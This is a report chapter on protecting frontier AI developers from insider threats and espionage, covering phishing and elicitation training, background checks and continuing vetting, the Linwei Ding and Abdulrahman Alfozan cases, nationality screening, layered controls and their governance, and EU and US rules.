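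Even a quick report of a fake email can come after someone has clicked on it. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that people had both clicked on and reported, and for nine of them the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. Reports also help less against carefully targeted attacks. If an attacker writes a different message to each of 20 people, one report warns the security team but doesn't show what the other 19 messages look like.

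It's also unclear whether training makes people report more phishing emails. In an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis said that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%, based on about 4,000 employees. In the full study, 9.9% of employees with that training reported the phishing email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, a relative increase of 11% that could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting.

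Feedback may work better. In Lain and colleagues' trial, people who were told they had correctly identified a phishing email went on to report more. The comparison was somewhat biased towards feedback, because the other group included people who had reported only harmless emails. But an automatic thank-you costs almost nothing, so a company doesn't need strong evidence before trying it.

Reporting rates vary widely between organisations. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, who reported 16.81% of them and clicked on 7.22%. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.62% and clicked on 12.47%. The Walmart results show that a workforce can report more of these emails than it clicks on, but the two studies used different emails, so the comparison doesn't show that Walmart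 trains its staff better.

Experts still disagree about phishing training, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) collects their views. On the evidence so far, a company should keep its lessons short and use them mainly to show staff how to report suspicious emails. It can then measure how long the first report takes to arrive and how quickly the security team removes the remaining emails.

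### What AI companies teach about spies

AI companies also warn their staff about elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in ordinary conversation. Most public accounts of this training are based on a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, which Mint republished as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. According to people familiar with OpenAI's training sessions, the company tells employees that rivals or foreign states might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee and asks about work.

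Some sessions include a story about an American diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redhead, and finally a young man. OpenAI also has some practical rules:

- Don't wear the company's logo outside the office.
- Use a screen protector on public transport so that other passengers can't read the screen.
- Wipe whiteboards after use, in case a spy has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff.

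The company often repeats these rules on Slack. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* relayed in Chinese some details that the New York Post had added about Anthropic. Anthropic has banned almost all merchandise with its logo and reminds staff to hide their badges when they leave the office. The World Journal article also retold the playground story as a real encounter, although the Wall Street Journal had described it as a training scenario, so the article is weak evidence that spies have approached OpenAI's staff in playgrounds.

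No published trial appears to have tested whether any of this training works. Results from phishing training can't be assumed to apply, because the two situations are so different. An employee handles a phishing email in seconds, among dozens of others. A false friendship may take months to develop, which gives the employee time to become suspicious and ask the security team for advice, but also time to grow fond of the spy and stop wanting to know the truth.

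The practical rules need less evidence to justify them, because they don't rely on employees recognising a spy. Wiping a whiteboard removes the information on it, and a manager can easily check that people do it. Hiding a badge takes almost no effort and makes it harder to pick out an employee in a café near the office, though it won't stop a foreign intelligence agency that can find researchers' names on their papers and online profiles.

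A company could test whether training changes the behaviour that depends on staff judgement. It could brief a random half of a group of volunteers, then later send actors to strike up conversations with all of them at conferences. If 30% of the unbriefed volunteers gave away something confidential and the briefing cut that to 15%, about 240 conversations would usually be enough to detect the difference. The actors would have to report to the company's own security staff, and it would be unethical to test romantic approaches this way.

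The test would cost money, but so does the training. A one-hour briefing for 3,000 people costs $600,000 in staff time at $200 an hour. Without waiting for the test, a company can compare how many suspicious approaches employees report before and after a briefing. An increase would suggest that people remember whom to tell, though it wouldn't show what they had already told the person who approached them.

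## What can background checks find, and what do they miss?

Background checks are meant to catch employees who want to sell secrets, since training does little to stop them. A background check is the part of vetting done before hiring, and continuing vetting repeats some of the checks throughout employment. Both can find only what has already left a trace, and most known spies seem to have decided to spy after they were hired.

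### Kinds of vetting

The table shows the main checks and who may carry them out in the United States.

| Check | What it can reveal | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | A false name, forged papers | Every employer must check, but may not insist on particular documents |
| Education and employment | Invented degrees, hidden employers | The employer or a screening firm |
| Criminal record | Convictions for theft, fraud or hacking | Usually a screening firm, with the candidate's written permission |
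| Financial record | Heavy debts, bankruptcy | A screening firm, with permission, though some states allow this only for certain jobs |
| Conflicts of interest | A second job, a start-up, foreign funding | The employer, by asking and by searching public registers |
| Government clearance | All of the above, plus foreign contacts and what acquaintances say | Only the government, for people who need classified information |
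| Continuing vetting | New debts, arrests, outside work or unexplained travel | The employer, within the same limits, or the government for people it has cleared |

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company that buys a report from a screening firm to tell the candidate in a separate document. Before rejecting a candidate because of the report, the company must give them a copy so they can dispute mistakes. California, where several leading AI developers are based, generally bars employers from asking about convictions until they make a conditional offer. It also restricts credit checks, with an exception for some jobs that involve trade secrets.

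Even identity checks can fail. In July 2024 the training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using the stolen identity of an American with a clean record. KnowBe4 caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. Meeting new staff in person before giving them a laptop would make this trick much harder.

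Asking staff about conflicts of interest is cheap, and it suits AI companies because employees often take research knowledge to a start-up or a second job. An employee can lie, but lying gives the company a clear reason to dismiss them.

### Five people among 5,000

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, and five of them would betray it. A background check flags three of those five and 2% of everyone else, or about 100 honest people. These figures are invented, and the real rate for honest staff may be higher than 2%, since many of them have debts or close relatives abroad.

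| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would betray the company | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Would not | 100 | 4,895 | 4,995 |
| Total | 103 | 4,897 | 5,000 |

The check misses two of the five people who would betray the company, and about 97% of the people it flags are innocent. If *b* is the share of staff who would betray the company, *s* the share of them the check flags, and *f* the share of honest staff it flags, then the chance that a flagged person would betray the company is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.02, this is 0.0006 / 0.02058, or 2.9%.

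That is still 29 times the average employee's risk, so the company has good reason to look more closely at the 103, but not to fire them all. For half the flags to be right, the check would have to flag only one honest person in about 1,700, instead of one in 50.

A second check can reduce the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about four of the 103 people remain under suspicion, and about two of those are true cases. But the two checks together miss more than three of the five true cases, because the second clears some of the people the first one caught.

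All of this assumes that the five already have something to hide when they apply. If only one of them intended to betray the company at that point, a hiring check would have a 60% chance of catching that person and almost no chance of catching the other four. It would still flag about 100 honest people.

### What the records of American spies show

The best evidence on when insiders become disloyal comes from government spies. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US military research centre, keeps a database of American citizens involved in espionage, nearly all of whom were convicted or prosecuted. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 of them. When they began spying, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not; the status of the other nine is unknown. About two thirds had therefore passed a government check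 that was probably more thorough than any a private employer could make.

This doesn't mean that vetting fails two thirds of the time. Most secrets are held by people with clearances, and the database leaves out people whom vetting rejected or deterred, as well as spies who haven't been caught. It also includes people who weren't spies in the usual sense, such as John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor who let a Chinese and an Iranian student work on export-controlled drone research.

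A background check on a 25-year-old recruit can't reveal the debts and grievances they will have at 45. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) studied 150 cases up to 2001 and concluded, in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, that very few people seek access to secrets intending to spy, though PERSEREC doesn't give an exact count of those who decided to spy after they were hired. According to Fischer, in *Espionage*, a separate government project interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies, and none had taken a position of trust with that intention. Imprisoned spies may prefer to describe themselves as people who gave in to temptation, but about half of the spies who began after 1990 were at least 40, which is also consistent with deciding to spy after being hired.

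Some exceptions have been damaging. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and passed on secrets for 17 years. Hiring checks sometimes catch such people. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver about $70,000 to seek a government job, and American authorities caught him in 2010 while he was applying to the CIA.

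Herbig and Wiskoff also looked for the warning signs that clearance officials use. They found at least one in 80% of the spies. 44% had close foreign ties, 39% had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27% used illegal drugs. We don't know how common these signs were among colleagues who never spied, so a company can't use these figures to decide whom to reject. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that such signs can't predict espionage.

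At least six people in their study passed a government check while already spying. James Hall, an army warrant officer, sold documents to Soviet and East German intelligence for seven years. He kept his clearance through two reinvestigations, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it.

### Checking again after hiring

Herbig and Wiskoff wanted the government to put more of its effort into checking existing staff, because people change. At the time, officials reinvestigated holders of the highest clearances every five years. If an employee's troubles start at a random time, a five-year cycle detects them after two and a half years on average, and a monthly search of court and credit records detects them after about two weeks. By late 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce in automated checks of this kind.

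Repeated checks caught Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later. An AI company can't use that test, because federal law bars most private employers from giving polygraphs. The tests are also unreliable. Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow.

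The prospect of a check can also push an employee toward spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. He feared that he would lose his clearance and his job after his coming reinvestigation, so he tried to sell documents about stealth aircraft to the Soviets. A company should therefore make it safe for employees to admit to problems such as debt or blackmail, and offer loans or legal help so that they have less reason to sell secrets.

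Credit records may also be less informative than they used to be. Herbig counted money as a motive for 45% of the spies who began in the 1980s, but only 28% of those who began later. Well-paid AI researchers are perhaps even less likely to spy because of debt.

Colleagues may notice warning signs that don't appear in any record. Heuer reports in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over two decades had approached the buyer themselves, or had joined a close friend who had. The people around them were better placed to notice than any border official. Co-workers helped to expose Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, after noticing that he kept asking for documents unrelated to his job. But when two people walked in on Jeffrey Carney, an air force sergeant, photographing secret papers, they apologised for disturbing him and left.

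Ongoing vetting produces false alarms every year. If the hypothetical check wrongly flags a random 2% of the 4,995 honest staff each year, it will have flagged about 480 of them at least once after five years (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%). Limiting the check to 300 people with access to weights or major insights would cut the false alarms to six a year. Most flags will have an innocent explanation, so a flag should lead to a private conversation with someone outside the employee's chain of command.

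Concentrating vetting on a few people can also miss spies who work through someone else. Of the 62 spies without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. An AI company should therefore keep some lighter vetting for everyone, such as an annual declaration of outside work.

### Linwei Ding

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described the chips, networking and software in the supercomputers that train Google's AI models. They totalled about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología*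 (2026).

Around June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He visited it late that year and joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document saying that the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that an intern used Ding's identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

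In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors had not proved that intent, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Department of Justice had stressed after the verdict that Ding applied to a state-backed talent programme and promised to help China catch up in computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. Chhabria also saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

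On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentencing guidelines had suggested no more than six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

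A hiring check in 2019 would very probably have found nothing, because none of the conduct in the case dates from before 2022. Continuing vetting had a better chance of detecting it. An annual question about outside work would have forced Ding to disclose the Rongshu job or lie about it, and a search of Chinese business news might have exposed the lie.

Google's technical controls missed the copying for more than a year. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which avoided immediate detection. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding assured an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. He then resigned. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched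 its network records only then, and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he threw out the espionage counts, though at sentencing he described it as systematic and brazen. A more careful thief could presumably have taken more than the hundreds of files lost here. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts would have helped, as would comparing card swipes in California with logins from China. The defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's staff and contractors. The jury didn't accept this as an excuse, but it is a good argument for compartments, which limit what an insider can take whatever his record.

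### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI's product team as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, a team that searches for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said the device used advanced encryption and could send out data unnoticed, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

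The room had no camera at the time. Footage from nearby showed Alfozan close to it nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to the criminal complaint described in Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI installed a camera, which allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found his wallet and a similar recorder. The company gradually reduced his access to avoid alerting him, and dismissed him on 9 October, the day the FBI arrested him.

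Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using a device to intercept conversations. He pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. The complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings. According to NDTV, a later court filing says that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and wanted to hire him for a planned AI company, and that Alfozan searched for which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

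It is harder to say what a hiring check could have shown in this case, because nobody has published when the contact with the royal began. If it began before July 2025, a question about foreign officials might have revealed it, provided he answered honestly. If it began later, only ongoing vetting could have helped. Even then, outside job offers are weak evidence, since AI engineers receive them constantly.

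The physical search found the recorder, and would have found it no matter who had planted it. Other controls apparently failed to stop Alfozan earlier. A door that opened only for authorised staff might have kept him out of the room, and an alert on his searches might have led someone to ask why a product engineer needed executives' calendars. His job also shows the limits of vetting only the people who handle weights, because someone without access to a secret can still try to record others discussing it.

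### Nationality is a poor screen

Both men were foreign nationals, but a company that avoided hiring people from particular countries would reject many honest people for each dishonest one. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, about four times their 3.8% share of the American population in 2000. Suppose that one in 1,000 native-born employees and four in 1,000 foreign-born employees would betray a company. If the company rejected every foreign-born candidate, it would turn away 249 honest people for each dishonest one.

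It would still have to deal with native-born spies, who were 65% of the more recent group in a 2008 PERSEREC study that Secrecy News summarised. The database covers only American citizens, so it provides no direct evidence about staff on visas. The Chinese-born spies whom American prosecutors have charged mostly took commercial secrets that had little to do with national security, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That is only partly reassuring for an AI company, which wants to protect its commercial secrets.

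A person's specific ties abroad are more informative than their citizenship. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two fifths of the spies with relatives, close friends or business abroad, compared with 6% of the others. Soviet agents coerced one spy with such ties, Svetlana Tumanova, by threatening her family in the USSR. A company can ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about contact with foreign officials and pressure on relatives, and offer help to anyone who reports either.

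American law also prohibits most screening by nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but this protection does not cover most people on temporary visas. Employers may require citizenship where a law, regulation or government contract demands it.

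Export controls complicate screening, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. A company may then need a licence before that person can do the work, but it has to keep the licence question separate from hiring. General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking export compliance.

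The Justice Department's China Initiative cast suspicion too widely. It began in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage and came to include many academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, but only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some cases were unfinished and some defendants were abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

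The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Its review found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, but even if far fewer left, the loss would be serious. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned theirs in the United States.

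Nowrasteh (2021) argues in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* that the benefits of measures against spying should exceed their costs. A ban on Chinese researchers would fail that test for almost any AI company, and the people it drove away might well take their skills to a rival.

### Clearances for AI staff

Ordinary vetting can also drive candidates away. If a company makes 1,000 offers a year and a three-week check leads 3% of candidates to take another job, it loses 30 people. It can reduce this loss by letting new staff start on unrestricted work while the check continues. Searches of employees' finances or social media also intrude on their private lives, so a company should collect only the information it will use and delete it on a schedule.

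Government clearances would add much more delay, often over six months for the highest levels. Supporters think the delay is worthwhile because investigators can search intelligence files that no employer can see, and might recognise a candidate's friend as a foreign intelligence officer, for example. Officials could also tell cleared staff about specific threats that they can't describe to anyone else. RAND's level 5 for insights calls for cleared personnel or an equivalent check, which is reasonable if the attacker is a leading state.

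The strongest objection to clearances is that they normally require American citizenship, so extending them to all research staff would exclude many of the people who now build the models, including some from allied countries. A clearance is also weak evidence of what someone will do ten years later, as the 138 cleared spies in PERSEREC's data show.

Clearances would also give the government power over who may work at a private company. American courts rarely review the merits of a decision to deny or revoke one. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and to suspend the clearances of his colleagues at the security company SentinelOne. An AI researcher who could lose their career this way might hesitate to criticise the government, or to warn the public about a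 model that an agency wanted to use.

For now, AI companies should seek clearances mainly for a small group, such as senior security staff who need to hear about threats and people who work on classified projects. For other sensitive roles, including those held by foreign nationals, the government could search its own records at the company's request and with the employee's consent, and report only whether it had a serious concern. These searches would need a clear legal basis and an independent way to challenge mistakes, because most of the people flagged would probably be innocent.

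## How do the controls fit together in one security programme?

Vetting misses people who turn disloyal after a company hires them, so other controls have to limit such a person's access, detect misuse of it and revoke it in time. The same controls also work against an intruder who has taken over an honest employee's account. In a security programme, every control has an owner, and somebody regularly checks that it still works.

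### One researcher, from job offer to departure

Suppose a frontier developer with 3,000 staff offers Joanna Reid a job studying training data. Her future manager has listed the systems the job requires, and none holds model weights. Reid therefore gets a standard check of her identity, work history and outside interests, and starts on unrestricted work while the screening firm finishes. The check may miss something, so passing it shouldn't give her wide access.

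On her first day, Reid shows her passport at the office and collects a managed laptop and two hardware keys. An impostor with a stolen identity, like the North Korean whom KnowBe4 hired, would have trouble passing this check. Her keys won't work on a fake login page, and the laptop installs updates automatically. But malware could still use a session she has opened, with all the permissions of her account.

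Role-based access limits that damage. The personnel department records Reid's job, and the login system grants her only the permissions that go with it. Any extra permission ends after 30 days unless her manager renews it. But these limits don't stop her from telling a fake recruiter what she knows.

An employee's security briefing takes less than an hour and mostly covers whom to tell about a suspicious approach. If she forgets it or trusts the wrong person, compartmentalised access to information limits how much she could give away.

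After 18 months Reid moves to a team that is developing a new training method. Companies can easily neglect internal moves because nobody is joining or leaving the company. Reid's company asks her again about outside work and contact with foreign officials, adds her to the new compartment and removes her old permissions the same day. If it relied on a review every six months instead, an unnecessary permission would last three months on average.

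Reid can now legitimately open files that a rival would pay for. Permissions alone can't stop her from stealing them, so the company needs monitoring to detect theft. The monitoring system raises an alert because she has copied 4,000 files to an outside storage account. A colleague has also reported that she is talking to a start-up. Investigators learn that the storage belongs to a university working with the company under a signed agreement, and that Reid turned the start-up down. They tell her the result and add the university project to the company's records so it won't cause another alert.

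Investigators can also clear the wrong person, as Google's did when Linwei Ding explained away an upload. The company therefore needs a reliable way to remove access when someone leaves. When Reid resigns, it closes her accounts and live sessions, disconnects her applications, stops any AI agents running under her name, changes the shared passwords she knew and collects her laptop and keys. If 450 people leave each year and each has access to 40 systems, staff must remove 18,000 permissions. If they did this by hand with 99% accuracy, they would miss 180. A single login for all 40 systems would prevent most of these mistakes.

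Reid will still remember the training method. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the company has to rely on her confidentiality agreement, trade secret law and the method losing its value over time.

### Controls that fail together

Suppose three controls each miss one theft in five. If they fail independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of thefts get past all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that the thief has an administrator account that can switch off all three, the share rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%. Adding a fourth such control that the same account can switch off lowers it only to 5.2%. Dividing the administrator's powers so that the 5% chance falls to 1% lowers it to 1.8% with just the original three controls.

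Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends this kind of separation, so that no one person or team can make changes that affect the whole system. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that the company similarly aimed to design systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at the same time for a catastrophe to occur. He gave no test results.

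### Who runs the programme

A senior executive has to be able to delay a project for security reasons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most capable models, divides responsibility for risk among several roles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, a company can satisfy the code by having the heads of research or product manage the risks from their own work, while an executive with no responsibility for either area monitors those risks. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees these executives, and an internal auditor reports to the committee. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for this part of the code.

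OpenAI employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). NDTV reported that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing internal systems. A product executive can redirect engineers quickly, but he also has launches to deliver, so someone without launch targets should judge whether the security work is good enough.

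The executive needs an asset list showing where each set of weights and each important insight is, who owns it and who can access it. The company can check the list by asking outside testers who haven't seen it to find sensitive machines. If they find 60 and six are missing from the list, the list probably covers about 90% of the machines that testers can find.

An insider-risk team connects information that different departments hold. Security staff can see an employee's large download, personnel staff know that the employee resigned yesterday, and lawyers know which records the company may search. The *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* from NPSA, Britain's protective security agency, calls for visible board support and specialists from across the business. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk lead to combine data from different sources, investigate suspicious activity with the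 legal and personnel departments, and run awareness training.

The team can do a lot of harm if it treats every alert as proof of guilt. A company should write its rules for investigations before it has a suspect:

- Investigators record their reason for opening a case, and a lawyer approves each wider search.
- They start with company records and ask for a personal phone only when those records can't answer a specific question.
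- The employee hears the allegation and can reply before any dismissal. If early warning would let them destroy evidence, the company can suspend their access first.
- Someone outside the employee's project and chain of command makes the decision.

Staff need a way to raise safety concerns that is separate from leak investigations, because a researcher who criticises a model may also be the subject of one. The EU code lists, as a sign of a healthy culture, protection from retaliation for people who give information to the authorities.

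Outsiders should test the programme too, and the company has to act on what they find. Independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI had at first ignored their reports of flaws that exposed employees' communications. A company could set a deadline, such as one working day, for a qualified person to answer each report.

The executive also needs figures that show what the controls don't cover. If 98% of 5,000 accounts have phishing-resistant login, 100 don't. Attackers got into Microsoft through a single old test account, so the report to the board should give the number of exceptions and what each of those accounts can reach. Other useful figures are how long it takes to close a leaver's accounts and how many internet-facing machines have overdue security fixes.

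### What to do first

The table compares a frontier developer with a 40-person company that adapts models anyone can download. The small company should worry more about customers' data and its own passwords than about its weights.

| Control | Small company | Frontier developer | Attacker addressed | Cost to staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible executive, list of assets | First week | First week | All | Low | Mostly judgment |
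| Hardware keys, strict resets | First month | First month, starting with administrators | Phishers, criminals | Low | Strong |
| Managed devices, fast updates | First month | First month, starting with internet-facing systems | Opportunists, criminals | Low | Strong for known flaws |
| Access by role, removal on leaving | Three months, using a checklist | Three months, automated | Intruders, insiders | Low to moderate | Real cases, no trials |
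| Short briefing, reporting button | Three months | Three months | Phishers, recruiters | Low | Good for reporting, weak for lessons |
| Outside testing | Once a year | Continuous | Skilled intruders | Low for most staff | Good at finding flaws |
| Background checks | Administrators | Before access to weights or major insights | Dishonest applicants | Moderate | Weak |
| Insider-risk team, monitoring | Basic alerts, a lawyer on call | Six months | Insiders, hijacked accounts | Moderate, with some loss of privacy | Real cases, no trials |
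| Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Only for valuable weights | Six months | Criminals, insiders, some states | Moderate | Clear arithmetic, few public tests |
| Formal compartments | No | One year, for a few methods | Insiders, states | High | Expert opinion |
| Isolated sites | No | Plan now, test one small site | Leading states | Very high | Untested against such states |

The evidence clearly supports starting with hardware keys and updates, but the deadlines and the order of the other controls are matters of judgment. A company that has just lost an engineer to a rival might reasonably set up monitoring before it pays for outside tests. No security study can determine how much research a developer should give up to resist a leading state, because that depends on what the developer thinks its next model could do.

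Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need level 4 or 5 to start planning buildings, personnel checks and supplier checks now.

### Promises and practice

In March 2025 Anthropic announced several of the controls that Reid encountered. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company planned multiple clearance levels for staff, permissions for each role, education on insider risk, rewards for reporting risks internally, an executive risk council and sweeps of its offices for hidden devices. These plans were sensible, but the announcement doesn't show how many employees the clearance levels cover or how often the sweeps take place. The evidence that OpenAI sweeps its offices is better, because a sweep found the recorder in its conference room.

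Accounts of OpenAI's largest recent effort differ. One person told Reuters that Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time for finding and fixing weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* calls them product engineers. All three accounts probably describe the same campaign. If the engineers moved for only a few weeks, they could clear a backlog, but OpenAI would still need permanent staff to stop another from building up.

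OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports the company's own results from a recent security sprint. More than 250 people examined over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote all the fixes, and OpenAI had to reverse only 0.53% of them. Later checks showed that some fixes were in the code but had not reached every machine, so OpenAI expanded its testing of live systems. A company should count a flaw as fixed only after testing the fix on live systems.

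These figures show that OpenAI did real work, but not how many serious flaws remain. On 3 November it said it was planning another sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's business software, would test OpenAI's defences. In the same statement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, about 26 times what the Hacktron researchers received for reaching its internal code. The higher reward gives skilled outsiders a better reason to look for flaws, but the sprint is still only planned.

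Outside ratings of safety frameworks also measure what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' published policies with 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. The scores cover all kinds of AI risk, and a company with strong unpublished controls could still score badly. Even so, the low governance scores are hard to excuse, because companies can appoint auditors without any new scientific research.

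### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the strongest rules. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

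The security appendix of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers much of this programme. It calls for multi-factor authentication, regular updates, a register of every place that stores weights, and a review, at least every six months, of who can access unreleased weights. Companies should run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get that access, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They should also test their defences and the integrity of their personnel. A company may replace any listed measure if it explains how the alternative achieves the same purpose.

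The code has some large gaps, however. It doesn't specify phishing-resistant login, so a company could argue that text-message codes are enough. Its security commitment covers models and the infrastructure around them but largely leaves out research knowledge. Background checks under the code might not have covered Ding, who took files about Google's supercomputers, or Abdulrahman Alfozan, a product engineer at OpenAI.

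The code also stops requiring protection for a model once anyone can download a more capable one (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). This is mostly reasonable, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, which may still be secret.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, use outside assessors and make sure that staff follow it. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, as BillTrack50 notes, but it sets no minimum level of security and doesn't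 require background checks.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A spy could therefore copy a model without the developer having to report it. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those frameworks vague.

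New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws leave the choice of security controls mostly to the company.

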